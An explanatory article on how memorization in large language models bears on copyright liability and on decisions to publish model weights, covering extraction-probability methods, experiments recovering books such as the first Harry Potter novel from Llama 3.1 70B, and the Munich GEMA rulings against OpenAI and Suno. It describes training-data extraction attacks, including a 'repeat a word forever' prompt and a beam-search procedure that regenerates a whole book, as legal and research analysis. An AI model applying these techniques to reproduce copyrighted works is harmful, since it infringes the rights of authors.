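# How copyright liability for memorization shapes decisions to release model weights

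## Memorization and copyright: the background

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train the model with an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a very large collection of books, articles, web pages and code, much of it under copyright. The weights mostly encode general patterns of language and fact, but sometimes they also encode particular passages closely enough that the model can reproduce them. Researchers call this memorization.

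Suppose a developer has just trained a model and suspects that it can reproduce parts of some novels in the training data. The developer can release it as an open-weight model, publishing the weights for anyone to download and run on their own machines. Or it can offer a hosted model, which users reach through an app or a programming interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. If the weights legally count as a copy of the novels, publishing them gives that copy to everyone who downloads the model. With hosting, the developer keeps the copy and can run software that may block the passages from the model's output. How much this should worry the developer depends on some technical facts about models and a few basic rules of copyright.

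### How a model produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Software splits the prompt into tokens and passes them through the model's layers, where the weights determine how strongly each token influences the calculation. The model then outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. In an example from *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026), the token "Potter" may have a high probability after "Harry", "Truman" a lower one, and thousands of others almost none.

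A separate decoding rule then picks one token from the list. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text, apart from small differences between machines. Other rules draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, sometimes from only the few most probable tokens, so one run may continue with "Potter" and the next with "Truman". The program adds the chosen token to the prompt and repeats the calculation. The weights stay the same throughout, so variety in the outputs comes from the decoding.

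The probability of a longer passage follows by multiplication. For a prompt p and a continuation made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, define it as

q(y | p) = q(y₁ | p) × q(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × q(yₙ | p, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token, given everything before it, under a particular set of weights and a particular decoding rule. If p is a passage from a book and y is the text that follows it in the book, the product is the extraction probability of y. It shrinks quickly as y gets longer. A model that gives each of fifty successive tokens a probability of one half has about one chance in a quadrillion of producing all fifty, while at 99 percent per token the chance is about 60 percent. A high extraction probability for a long passage therefore means that the weights make the book's wording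 very likely at nearly every step, which a general command of English would not do.

### The model and the system around it

People who use ChatGPT or Claude reach the model only through a larger system. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, describe what such a system usually does. It may add hidden instructions to the user's prompt, reject some prompts before they reach the model, and check the generated text before the user sees it. An output filter does this last kind of check, blocking or changing outputs that match protected works. Lee and colleagues call the matching an imperfect process, but a hosting company can keep improving it.

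The decoding and filtering software is not part of the weights, so someone who downloads an open-weight model chooses the decoding rule and decides whether to filter anything. The download does include the safeguards added by alignment, a further stage of training that changes the weights to make a model follow instructions and decline certain requests. But the downloader can train the model further too, and Lee and colleagues note that such fine-tuning could undo a refusal to recite copyrighted text.

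Published weights are also hard to withdraw or restrict. Meta first offered the weights of its Llama model only to people who applied for them, but they soon leaked onto the message board 4chan. Some developers offer a model both for download and through a web application, as Stability AI has done with its image generator Stable Diffusion. In that case, the same memorized picture could be easy to get from the downloaded model but hard to get from the website.

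### What memorization means

Lawyers and engineers have used the word "memorization" for different things, and *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines it for a legal audience. On its definition, a model has memorized a piece of training data when it is possible, by any means, to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Regurgitation happens when the model generates such a copy as output, whatever the user intended. Extraction is regurgitation in which the user prompted the model in order to get the copy. Every regurgitation is proof of memorization, but a model can have memorized a passage for years without anyone finding a prompt that makes the model output it.

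In December 2023, the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging, among other things, that ChatGPT would continue the opening of a *Times* article with hundreds of words of the original. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the newspaper's argument by saying that a toothpick also infringes, since anyone who measures it precisely enough and translates the digits in the right way can read today's lead article off it. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that the toothpick's "prompt", the measuring instructions, must already contain the whole article. ChatGPT produced text that was not in its prompt, and that text could only have come from the weights.

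In a small experiment of their own, they asked ChatGPT to repeat the opening monologue of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, and it did. It repeated equally well a parody about spices that they had just made up, so the repetition was no evidence of memorization. By contrast, in an attack by researchers at Google DeepMind, an earlier version of ChatGPT was told to repeat a single word, such as "book", forever. It eventually produced other text, including a near-exact copy of a biography of the novelist Holly Black. This points to memorization, because the prompt did not contain the biography.

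Cooper and colleagues propose running the same test on comparable text that the model cannot have seen, to establish how improbable a match must be before it rules out chance or predictable prose. When they did this with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, it reproduced the next ten tokens of unseen Wikipedia passages about 24 percent as often as those of passages from its training data. This suggests that roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were predictable writing. Longer passages make the test much stricter, and fifty tokens is a common choice. For some books, the method supports a finding of memorization at probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁷, where nobody could obtain the passage by sampling. The team therefore reserves "extractable memorization" for passages that a realistic number of attempts will almost certainly produce. The difference between what the weights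 encode and what a person can extract from them may matter a good deal to a court.

Memorization also varies widely between works. Lemley and Cooper report that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B can generate nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel from a short prompt, but the same procedure recovered nothing from another novel known to be in Llama's training data. This makes general rates hard to interpret, as Nicholas Carlini, who led several of the early extraction studies, has told the lawyers who cite them. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, Carlini (2025) explains that his teams were looking for leaks of private data, so they prompted models adversarially and reported minimum figures. Their first study found 600 memorized examples in GPT-2, a small model by current standards, but the researchers had checked only 1,800 candidates by hand. In a later study of Stable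 Diffusion, they tested 350,000 training images and recovered 109. One legal filing gave this result as 109 out of 175 million because it counted each of the 500 attempts per image separately. Carlini thinks the papers show that models sometimes emit training data, and that neither side should draw conclusions about copyright from the rates.

A model's output might also infringe copyright without containing memorized material. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of a generated picture of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. The character is recognizable and somebody owns the rights to him, but no such picture was in the training data, so the model was combining things it had learned. A developer would therefore still have this problem after removing every memorized picture from the model.

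### Which acts copyright covers

Copyright reserves certain uses of a work to its owner and leaves others free. The most basic reserved use is reproduction, which means copying the work or a substantial part of it. A copy need not be legible to the naked eye. A Blu-ray disc, for example, is a copy of a film because a machine can play the film from it. The American statute similarly defines a copy by whether the work can be perceived or reproduced from it, and much of the argument about model weights starts from that definition.

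Distribution means passing copies to the public. According to Lee and colleagues, offering a file for download is not distribution under American law, but a completed download is. Copying within a single company is not distribution. They say the distribution right is involved when, for example, a developer makes a model available for download or other people later share the file, which is common with the Llama models.

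European and English law apply a different right to online files, communication to the public. It includes making a work available for people to access where and when they choose, and the owner does not have to prove that anyone accessed it. The European distribution right chiefly concerns physical copies. A developer who uploads weights containing a novel would therefore face a distribution claim in the United States and a communication claim in Germany or England. American law also has separate rights of public display and performance, but Lee and colleagues find it hard to see how weights could infringe them, since nobody can perceive a work by looking at the numbers.

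Copying may occur at three stages of a model's life. Before and during training, the developer collects and stores works, usually as complete literal copies. On the weights-as-copy theory, a model that has memorized a work is itself a copy of that work, whether or not anyone ever prompts it to produce the passage. The theory covers only memorized works, so a novelist whose book left no recoverable trace in the weights could complain about the training copies but not about the weights. Lastly, when a model regurgitates a passage, it makes a new copy on someone's screen or disk. An output filter can prevent these output copies but does not remove a copy in the weights.

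A copy in any of these places can still be lawful. The work may be in the public domain, the developer may have a license, or the passage may be too short or too factual for protection. For example, ChatGPT has regurgitated an alphabetical list of the fifty American states, which is too factual to be protected.

### Direct liability, secondary liability and fair use

Direct liability falls on the person who does the copying or distributing. In the United States it is strict: a developer who copies a protected work infringes even without knowing or intending it, unless some defense applies. Secondary liability falls on a person who is answerable for an infringement by someone else, and it requires something more about that person, such as an intention that the infringement should happen, or control over whoever commits it. (English lawyers also speak of "secondary infringement", but they mean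 dealing in infringing copies, for instance by importing or selling them.)

Whether a model's weights contain copies of protected works determines which kind of liability its developer faces. If they do, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue, the company that made the model is a direct infringer, and so is anyone who copies the file, subject to defenses. AI companies like to compare their models to video recorders, which some customers use for piracy and most do not, but a recorder contains no films when it leaves the factory. If the weights contain no protected works, the only copies left to dispute after training are the model's outputs. With an open-weight model, the obvious direct infringer is then the user who ran it, and the developer faces at most a secondary claim. With a hosted model, it is less clear who the direct infringer is, because the user typed the prompt but the company's machines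 made the copy.

In the United States the main defense is fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying after a court weighs four factors listed in the Copyright Act. The first is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it does something new with the work or merely replaces it. The second is the nature of the work, with novels and songs receiving stronger protection than factual writing. The third is how much the defendant took, and how important that part was, relative to the whole work. The fourth is the effect of the use on the work's market or value. Courts assess each use separately, so they may reach different conclusions about training copies, weights and outputs. Cooper and Grimmelmann suggest that even the same regurgitated passage could be fair use if it came from a free non-profit service and infringing if it came from a paid one.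 Germany and England have no general defense of this sort and rely on specific exceptions, including one for text and data mining that permits automated analysis under set conditions.

Copyright liability can arise from the training copies, the outputs, or the weights themselves, and publishing a model most directly affects liability for the weights. The developer makes the training copies before choosing whether to publish, so they are the same either way. Outputs can infringe in both cases, but after publication they are generated on other people's machines, where the developer can't filter them. If weights legally count as copies of memorized works, then even a hosted model's weights could infringe each time they are copied within the company. When the weights are published, every download creates another copy, and the developer could also face a claim for distribution or communication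 to the public. If the developer later finds a memorized novel and retrains the model to remove it, the copies already downloaded do not change.

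## Llama 3.1 70B: extracting whole books

In July 2024, Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers found that it had memorized more book text than any of the 13 other open-weight models they tested, including nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel. Lemley and Cooper, who rely on this result in their legal argument, ran the experiments with colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere. Lemley has represented AI companies, including Meta, in copyright suits, so the finding did not come from the plaintiffs' side.

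### Measuring a book fifty tokens at a time

The team tested 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta had included in the training data of its Llama models. Half were a random sample, and the team picked the other half to include books by authors who were suing Meta, along with a mix of famous and obscure titles. Software then moved a 100-token window along each book in heavily overlapping steps. The first 50 tokens in each window were the prompt, and the model had to match the next 50 exactly.

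The software feeds the whole window to the model once, without having it generate text, and the model returns its probabilities for the next token at every position. For each of the 50 tokens in the book's actual continuation, the software records the probability the model gave that token. Multiplying these 50 probabilities gives the continuation's extraction probability, p.

Someone who gives the model the prompt once fails to get the continuation with probability 1 − p. Someone who tries n times fails every time with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To succeed at least once with chance q, a person therefore needs

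n = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

tries, rounded up. At 0.99 per token, p is about 0.61, and four tries are enough for a 95 percent chance of success. If p is 0.001, the same chance takes about 2,995 tries.

The team counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.001. This threshold is strict, because over 50 tokens it requires an average probability (the geometric mean) of about 0.87 per token. No more than three of the 50 tokens can have a probability as low as 0.1, even if all the others have a probability of 1. The team also assumed that the model draws only from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, which makes the test stricter because p is zero if any token of the passage falls outside the top 40.

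### Results by book and model

Nine of the 14 models were Llama models of various sizes and generations. A tenth, Pythia, also had Books3 in its training data. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google have not disclosed whether they trained their models (DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2) on it. Microsoft did not train the last model, Phi 4, on any whole books in copyright. For five books and five of the models, the table shows the percentage of each book's characters that fall within at least one extracted continuation.

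| Book | Llama 1 65B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Phi 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 35 | 3 | 96 | 58 | 2 |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | 67 | 16 | 81 | 31 | 5 |
| *The Alchemist* | 12 | 3 | 49 | 6 | 1 |
| *Beloved* | 2 | under 1 | 13 | 2 | under 1 |
| *Sandman Slim* | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |

Most of the 200 books look like *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. The little that the models do reproduce from such books is often a copyright notice, a publisher's address or an author biography, which appear in many other places too. In random passages from Books3, Llama 3.1 70B reached the threshold only about 0.6 percent of the time. Defendants like to cite averages of this kind when they call memorization a rare bug. They are right about the average, but it hides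 the fact that the same model memorized nearly all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. (The copy in Books3 has a foreword and an appendix that the model did not memorize, which is why the table shows only 81 percent.)

The threshold matters less for the most heavily memorized books. About 43 percent of *Harry Potter* lies in continuations with an extraction probability of at least one half, so a person with the book could expect to extract each one within two tries.

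Results can differ sharply even between books by the same author. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 14 percent of Ta-Nehisi Coates's essay collection *We Were Eight Years in Power* and none of his memoir *The Beautiful Struggle*. Larger models generally memorized more than smaller ones, and each new generation of Llama tended to memorize more than the one before. But size and quality don't fully explain the differences, since Qwen 2.5 72B is about as large as Llama 3.1 70B and does better on standard benchmarks, yet memorized much less. Popular books are widely quoted and copied online, which probably explains part of the pattern, though the team doubts that it explains all of the memorization in Llama 3.1.

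### Regenerating *Harry Potter* from its opening words

Nobody could use this test to obtain a book they didn't already have, because every prompt is 50 tokens of the original. The team therefore tried something closer to copying by giving Llama 3.1 70B the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. D", the first few characters of the first *Harry Potter* novel, and letting the model continue.

The team used beam search, which extends several candidate continuations in parallel (here, eight) and returns the most probable one. The program generated 50 tokens at a time and added them to the prompt. Once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens, the program began dropping the oldest ones. After that, every prompt consisted of text the model had generated, except for chapter headings that the program inserted. At the end of a chapter, the model tended to produce the marker that ends a document, so the program replaced it with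 the next chapter's heading, such as "CHAPTER THREE".

On its ninth run, the team got a near-exact copy of the entire 304-page book, with a word-by-word similarity score of 99.2 percent against the original. Most of the differences were in formatting or in British and American spelling, and the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. The model also reproduced the pre-2004 wording of a sentence in which Hagrid talks about returning a motorbike, which at first looked invented. The publisher had later changed that sentence to fix a plot inconsistency.

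The procedure is sensitive to its settings, and the output drifts from the book if the program generates too much text at each step. The team did not find many other books that it could recover so completely. When the team ran the same program on the 19-word first line of Coates's essay "The Case for Reparations", the model produced about 10,000 words of near-exact text, roughly the first two thirds of the essay.

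The program failed to extract *Sandman Slim*, even though the team supplied the whole first paragraph as a prompt. The model generated a different story in a similar voice, then looped back to the opening paragraph. A prompt of two full pages did no better. The extraction probabilities explain the failure. In *Harry Potter*, the book's next word is nearly always among those the model rates most likely, so the output follows the text and each new prompt is again a passage from the book. The model gives the correct continuation of *Sandman Slim* a low probability from the start. Once the output departs from the book, every later prompt consists of the wrong text, so the extraction doesn't recover.

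The failed attempt did include the names of the hero and of a character called Mason Faim, neither of which was in the prompt. So the model had learned something about the novel, or perhaps about reviews of it, without encoding its prose. It is much harder to base a copyright claim on such facts and names than on 300 pages of a book's text.

### Ruling out chance

The team also ran the test on text the models could not have memorized, to check that its matches were not due to chance or predictable prose.

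One of these controls tested Phi 4 on books from Books3. In Coates's collection, only three passages crossed the threshold, apart from the copyright notice and a list of page numbers. They were quotations from the King James Bible, a speech by Malcolm X and Barack Obama's address to the 2004 Democratic convention, and Phi 4 could have learned all three from the web. Longer prompts did not change this result.

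The other control used four books published in 2025, after all 14 models had been trained. Again, only copyright notices and quotations from older sources crossed the threshold. For one of them, Emily Henry's novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the team tested Llama 3.1 70B on about 62,000 continuations with prompts of up to 800 tokens. Apart from the copyright notice, the most probable continuation had an extraction probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, which is 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold.

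The threshold of 0.001 was therefore much stricter than necessary to rule out luck. In later work on standards for extraction claims, Cooper and colleagues investigated how much lower it could be. They paired each of four books from Books3 with a book by the same author that was too recent to be in Llama 3.1's training data, and used the highest extraction probability in the newer book as the threshold for the older one. They first had to remove old quotations from the newer books. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which they paired with *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", a poem the model has memorized well. For Llama 3.1 70B, the resulting thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹.

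By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 percent of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but almost none of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. When the researchers made the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* 100,000 times higher, 55.6 percent of the novel still passed, which reduces the concern that a single companion book is an unreliable basis for a threshold.

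With the original threshold of 0.001, the figure for *The Da Vinci Code* was only about 10 percent. Both figures are sound, but they measure different things. At an extraction probability of 10⁻²¹, it takes about 3 × 10²¹ tries to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the passage. At a thousand tries a second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Someone who made 100,000 tries per passage could extract 12.3 percent of the novel. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff will probably quote the larger figure and the defendant the smaller one. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to ask how easily a work can be extracted, which would favor the smaller figure.

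### Copies with small changes

All the percentages so far are based only on exact matches. If the model reproduces 50 tokens of *The Great Gatsby* but puts a space after a dash where the book has none, the attempt counts as a failure. Under copyright law, however, a copy can infringe without being identical.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, also count continuations within five edits of the original, where each edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. When they prompted an early Llama model with a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, it had a 14 percent chance of continuing with the exact text. Its most probable continuation was a slightly different version, which an exact-match test would not count. Together, the exact text and its close variants had a probability of at least 72 percent.

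A passage has too many close variants to check them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to change just two tokens out of 50. Sampling would take about 100,000 samples per passage to give a reliable estimate near the threshold, so the researchers used beam search instead. Their program extends the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then adds up the probabilities of all the final results that are close enough to the original. This takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. The search may discard some close variants along the way, so the true probability is at least this total.

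For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, the method found 1,606 passages that met the threshold only when close variants counted, including 1,289 whose exact text had a probability of zero. The number of passages that needed close variants grew with model size, and the smallest Llama 2 had only 76. With OLMo 2 32B and Wikipedia, counting close variants raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42 to 2.57 percent. The rate for articles written after the model's training stayed close to zero, so the increase was not simply due to chance matches. The exact-match figures in the table above are probably also too low, especially for the large models.

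### What a failed extraction leaves open

A failed extraction is weak evidence that the weights do not contain a passage, because better methods keep finding text that earlier ones missed. Changing the prompt length alone can greatly change the result. Cooper and colleagues extracted about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts. But they extracted almost nothing from Junot Díaz's *This Is How You Lose Her* at any prompt length, and for several other books the gains leveled off well short of the whole text. They therefore count a passage above their test's threshold as memorized but make no claim about whether a passage below it is.

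Failure to extract a book also doesn't show whether it was in the training data. *Sandman Slim*, for example, was in Books3, which Meta used for training. An author who wants to challenge the copying of a book for training therefore needs other evidence, such as the developer's own records.

A successful extraction shows that the passage was in the training data, but not which document it came from. People have posted so many excerpts from *Harry Potter* that a model could have learned parts of it without training on the whole novel. For DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma, the team therefore claims only that particular passages were in the training data. It also tested models that simply continue a text, not the chatbots built from them, so its percentages do not predict what somebody would get by asking a chatbot for a chapter.

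### Published weights as a measuring instrument

All of these measurements start from the probability that the model gives to each token, which anyone who has downloaded the weights can read. A hosted model normally returns only finished text, after any output filtering. People have extracted parts of books from hosted models too, but only by prompting them and checking the output. For a passage with an extraction probability of 0.001, they would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. With the weights, a single pass through the model gives that probability exactly. Most of what Llama 3.1 70B has memorized of *The Da Vinci Code* would never appear in a sample, so no one would know it was there without access to the probabilities.

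The 14 models in the book experiments are all open-weight because the method requires the weights. The public evidence about memorized books is therefore mostly about companies that released their weights. An author who suspects Llama memorized a book can test it with a copy of the book and some rented computers. Models that companies only host may have memorized just as much, but an author would need the company's cooperation or a court order to measure them this way.

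Defendants can use the same measurements, and Meta could cite the result for *Sandman Slim*. But a developer can run all of these tests privately, whether or not it publishes the weights. Publication lets everyone else run them, including people with a reason to sue.

Access to the weights also lets plaintiffs run bad tests. One published method searches for an artificial prompt that makes the model produce a chosen sentence, and treats the sentence as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. With Llama 2 13B, Cooper and colleagues used this method to produce the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing every shot you don't take. They then used it to produce a remark that the model could not have memorized, because the basketball player Jalen Brunson made it during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained. A plaintiff who reported only the first result would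 seem to have found a memorized quotation. But a defendant could expose the mistake quickly, because anyone with the weights can run the second test.

Researchers can also keep measuring memorization long after a release. Meta published Llama 2 in 2023, and the method that found 1,606 more extractable passages of *The Great Gatsby* in its largest version dates from 2026. A developer can test for memorized books before release, but only with the methods available then.

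## GEMA v OpenAI and GEMA v Suno: weights held to be copies

In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court I held that two of OpenAI's models were copies of song lyrics they had memorized. In July 2026, it applied the same reasoning to the songs in a music generator made by the American company Suno. The claimant in both cases was GEMA, the German collecting society that manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers. OpenAI and Suno both host these models, so the court has not ruled on published weights. But its main finding is about what the weights contain, which is the same whether a developer hosts or publishes them.

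### Nine lyrics and a few simple questions

The first case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" and three children's songs by Rolf Zuckowski. The court's reasons appear in LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). (LG München I is the court's German abbreviation, and the title means "Unlawful reproduction through memorization of works in and by an AI language model".)

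GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of each song by title. In some chats they asked for the chorus first, then the first and second verses. They used GPT-4 and custom assistants built on GPT-4o, and switched off web search in the assistants so the text had to come from the model. However, the instructions described the assistants as experts who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and completely.

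ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics for five of the songs and mixed real lines with invented ones for the others. For example, it gave the 25-word chorus of "36 Grad" exactly and then made up a verse. It gave four correct lines from "Männer", which total only 15 words in German. The court held that even these short parts were original enough to be protected by copyright and remained recognizable among the invented lines.

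OpenAI accepted that all nine lyrics were in its training data. It argued that GEMA had provoked the outputs, and illustrated this with a riddle of 13 small tasks, such as finding another word for "without breath" or multiplying six by six. The one-word answers formed two lines of "Atemlos" and two of "36 Grad". The court agreed that a user can provoke an output this way, but thought the riddle supported GEMA's case. The riddle's tasks supply the lyrics word by word, whereas GEMA's questions contained little more than a title. Cooper and Grimmelmann drew the same distinction in answer to Cowen's toothpick analogy. The lyrics were also too long and complex to match by chance, so the court concluded that the models had memorized them.

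### From memorized lyrics to a copy

German courts define a reproduction as any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. The German rule implements a 2001 European directive, which covers temporary and permanent reproduction by any means and in any form. The court therefore had to decide whether the weights fixed the lyrics and could make them perceptible.

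LG München I reasoned that the lyrics were fixed in the weights because the weights sit on physical servers and contain the lyrics in a reproducible form. The court considered it enough that the model could generate statistically likely sequences of tokens that recognizably reproduce the lyrics, even though the model only calculates probabilities.

OpenAI objected that nobody could identify a separate set of numbers in the model as one of the lyrics. The court replied that a file can still be a copy if it loses detail, as an MP3 does when it leaves out the parts of a recording that people cannot hear, or if it scatters the information about a picture throughout the file, as a progressively stored JPEG does. The court also declined to decide how memorization works. OpenAI said that the model's parameters reflect what it learned from the whole training set, but the court considered this only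 a different description of the same fact.

Perceptibility was easier to establish, because anyone could read the lyrics on a screen after asking a simple question, and European law allows for such technical aids. The court added that a copy exists even if making the work perceptible takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters. It cited two scholars, Pesch and Böhme, in support and a leading commentary against. The case didn't depend on this point, since ordinary users could get the lyrics. It still matters a great deal for open-weight models, because researchers needed this kind of access to find most of what Llama 3.1 70B had memorized of *The Da Vinci Code*.

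### Why the text and data mining exception did not apply

OpenAI's main defense was the European exception for text and data mining, set out in a 2019 directive and in section 44b of the German Copyright Act. It lets anyone, including a company, copy works in order to analyze them automatically for information such as patterns, trends and correlations. The user must have lawful access to the works, and the copyright owner can opt out by reserving the right. The law requires no payment, on the theory that anyone may use the information in a work and that a copy made only to extract it does not compete with the work.

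The court distinguished three phases: collecting and preparing the training data, training the model, and using it. It accepted that the text and data mining exception applies to AI and can cover copies made in the first phase. (In December 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg also applied the exception to AI training, in a case about the image dataset LAION.) But the court did not extend the exception to copies that remain in the weights, because they serve no further analysis and so are not made for text and data mining. OpenAI's statement that it never intended its models to reproduce training data supported this conclusion.

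The court also refused to extend the exception by analogy, because the owners would receive nothing for a lasting copy of their work, although the risk of memorization comes entirely from the developers. The court added that if the state of the art cannot prevent memorization, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. Read literally, this would deny the exception to nearly every developer of a large model, even for works that left no trace in the weights. The court didn't need to go that far to decide a case about nine memorized lyrics, and an appeal court could uphold the result without relying on that statement.

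GEMA had reserved its rights in a notice on its website, and companies have argued about what form such a reservation must take. Under the court's reasoning, the form does not matter once a model has memorized a work, so a developer who respects every opt-out can still infringe if its model memorizes a work whose owner did not opt out.

### Why OpenAI answered for the outputs

Each output created further copies in the memory of the user's device and on the servers that store the chat history. Under German law, responsibility for these copies depends on who controlled the act of copying. LG München I held that OpenAI did, because it chose the training data, designed and trained the models, and operated them. A user who requests a song by its title merely triggers the process. Control could pass to a user who provokes an output, as in the riddle, but GEMA had not provoked the outputs in this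 case.

OpenAI compared itself to online services that record radio programs on a customer's instructions. German law treats the customer of such a service as the maker of the copy. The court rejected the comparison because a recording service has no influence on what it records, while OpenAI's models supplied the content. It also held that OpenAI had made the lyrics available to the public, since anyone could retrieve them at any time.

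The court found OpenAI at least negligent. The company had known since 2021 that its models memorize training data, because it had helped Carlini's team confirm the passages they extracted from GPT-2, and one of the study's authors worked at OpenAI. OpenAI asked for six months to comply with an injunction. The court refused, noting that GEMA had sent its warning letter more than a year earlier and that OpenAI itself estimated that training a new model takes six months.

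The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and in ChatGPT's outputs, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, or detention of up to six months. OpenAI must also tell GEMA how far it has used the lyrics and what it has earned from them, so that GEMA can calculate damages. An output filter might satisfy the part of the order about outputs, but not the part about the models.

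### Six songs from Suno

Suno's software generates complete recordings from a written description and any lyrics the user supplies. According to Munich Regional Court I (2026), Suno trained the model in the United States on millions of recordings. The company had taken the disputed songs from YouTube by getting around the "rolling cipher", a technical measure that hinders downloading. Suno stored the model on servers in Germany to reduce delays for German users.

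The Suno case concerned the music, but not the lyrics, of "Atemlos durch die Nacht" (whose lyrics were at issue in the OpenAI case), "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a style, such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices" for "Forever Young". They gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. They repeated each prompt, 4 times for "Mambo No. 5", 8 for "Rasputin", 12 for "Forever Young", 14 for "Daddy Cool", 124 for "Big in Japan" and 176 for "Atemlos". GEMA submitted one of the resulting recordings per song, and the judges listened to each alongside the original.

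Suno argued that GEMA had steered the model by giving it the full lyrics. The court answered that lyrics influence where the stresses fall but leave the melody, chords and tempo open. Repeating a prompt does not steer the model either, because the weights and the probabilities are the same on every attempt. The judges also cited a study by Roh and colleagues, who got Suno's model to produce close imitations of famous songs by entering nonsense words that sounded like the original lyrics.

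Suno also argued that its weights are too small to hold even 1 percent of the training data. The court considered this irrelevant because GEMA claimed only that six songs were in the weights. As with Llama and *Harry Potter*, a model that memorizes little of its training data on average may still have memorized a particular work.

The court loosened its definition of memorization in the Suno case. In the OpenAI case, it had described memorization as the complete adoption of the training data in the weights. Music models are designed to discard fine detail when they convert sound into tokens, so an exact copy is hardly possible. The court therefore said that the weights need only contain part of a work's content, as long as this goes beyond patterns and correlations.

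It found four kinds of infringement:

| Act | Place | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the songs to train the model | United States | Infringes American copyright and is not fair use |
| Storing the songs in the model's weights | Germany | Infringes the reproduction right, and the text and data mining exception does not apply |
| Offering the model and the music generator | Germany | Communicates the songs to the public |
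| Generating the recordings that GEMA submitted | Germany | Reproduces altered versions of the songs and communicates them to the public |

The second finding rests on the same reasoning as the OpenAI case. The court added that the text and data mining exception would not have applied anyway, because Suno had no lawful access to recordings it obtained by circumventing YouTube's protection.

On the third, GEMA won only with its fallback argument. German law has a specific right of making works available on demand and a broader right of communication to the public. The specific right requires that people can access the work at a time of their choosing. The court said this condition is not met if a user may have to enter the same prompt 176 times. GEMA claimed that many of its other attempts had also produced infringing music, but it had not submitted those recordings. The court therefore rejected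 the claim under the specific right and found an infringement of the broader one. GEMA had won under the specific right in the OpenAI case, where a few plain questions had produced the lyrics.

The first finding is unusual because a German court applied American law to copying in the United States. It based its jurisdiction on a German statute that lets a collecting society bring several claims against the same infringer before one court. The law firm Freshfields finds this basis unconvincing in *AI Training & Copyright Part 3* (2026). Lawmakers wrote the rule for concert promoters who toured Germany, and in the firm's view it gives no power over conduct abroad that has no real connection to Germany. Even if the ruling stands, an individual author or publisher could not use the rule.

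The court then decided that none of the four fair use factors favored Suno. It declined to follow the American rulings in *Kadrey v Meta* and *Bartz v Anthropic*, which had found training to be fair use, because they did not deal with copies inside a model. This is a fair reading of *Kadrey*, at least. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) also finds no analysis of weights as copies in *Kadrey*, which discusses memorization only as a risk that the model might regurgitate the plaintiffs' books.

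The Munich judges added that rejecting fair use would not block progress, because not every model memorizes its training data and developers can buy licenses. Freshfields objects that the judges had little evidence of harm to the market for the songs, appointed no expert on American law, and looked at what happened to individual songs instead of the model's overall purpose. American courts are not bound by the ruling, so it is a poor guide to how fair use will develop in the United States.

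The penalties are the same as in the OpenAI case, up to €250,000 for each violation or up to six months' detention. Suno must also provide information and pay damages for four of the songs. After the hearing, Suno told the court it no longer kept any weights on German servers. The court disregarded the statement because it came too late. In any case, the court said, a company that has infringed must give a binding undertaking, backed by a penalty, before a court will assume it won't infringe again.

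### Objections to the reasoning

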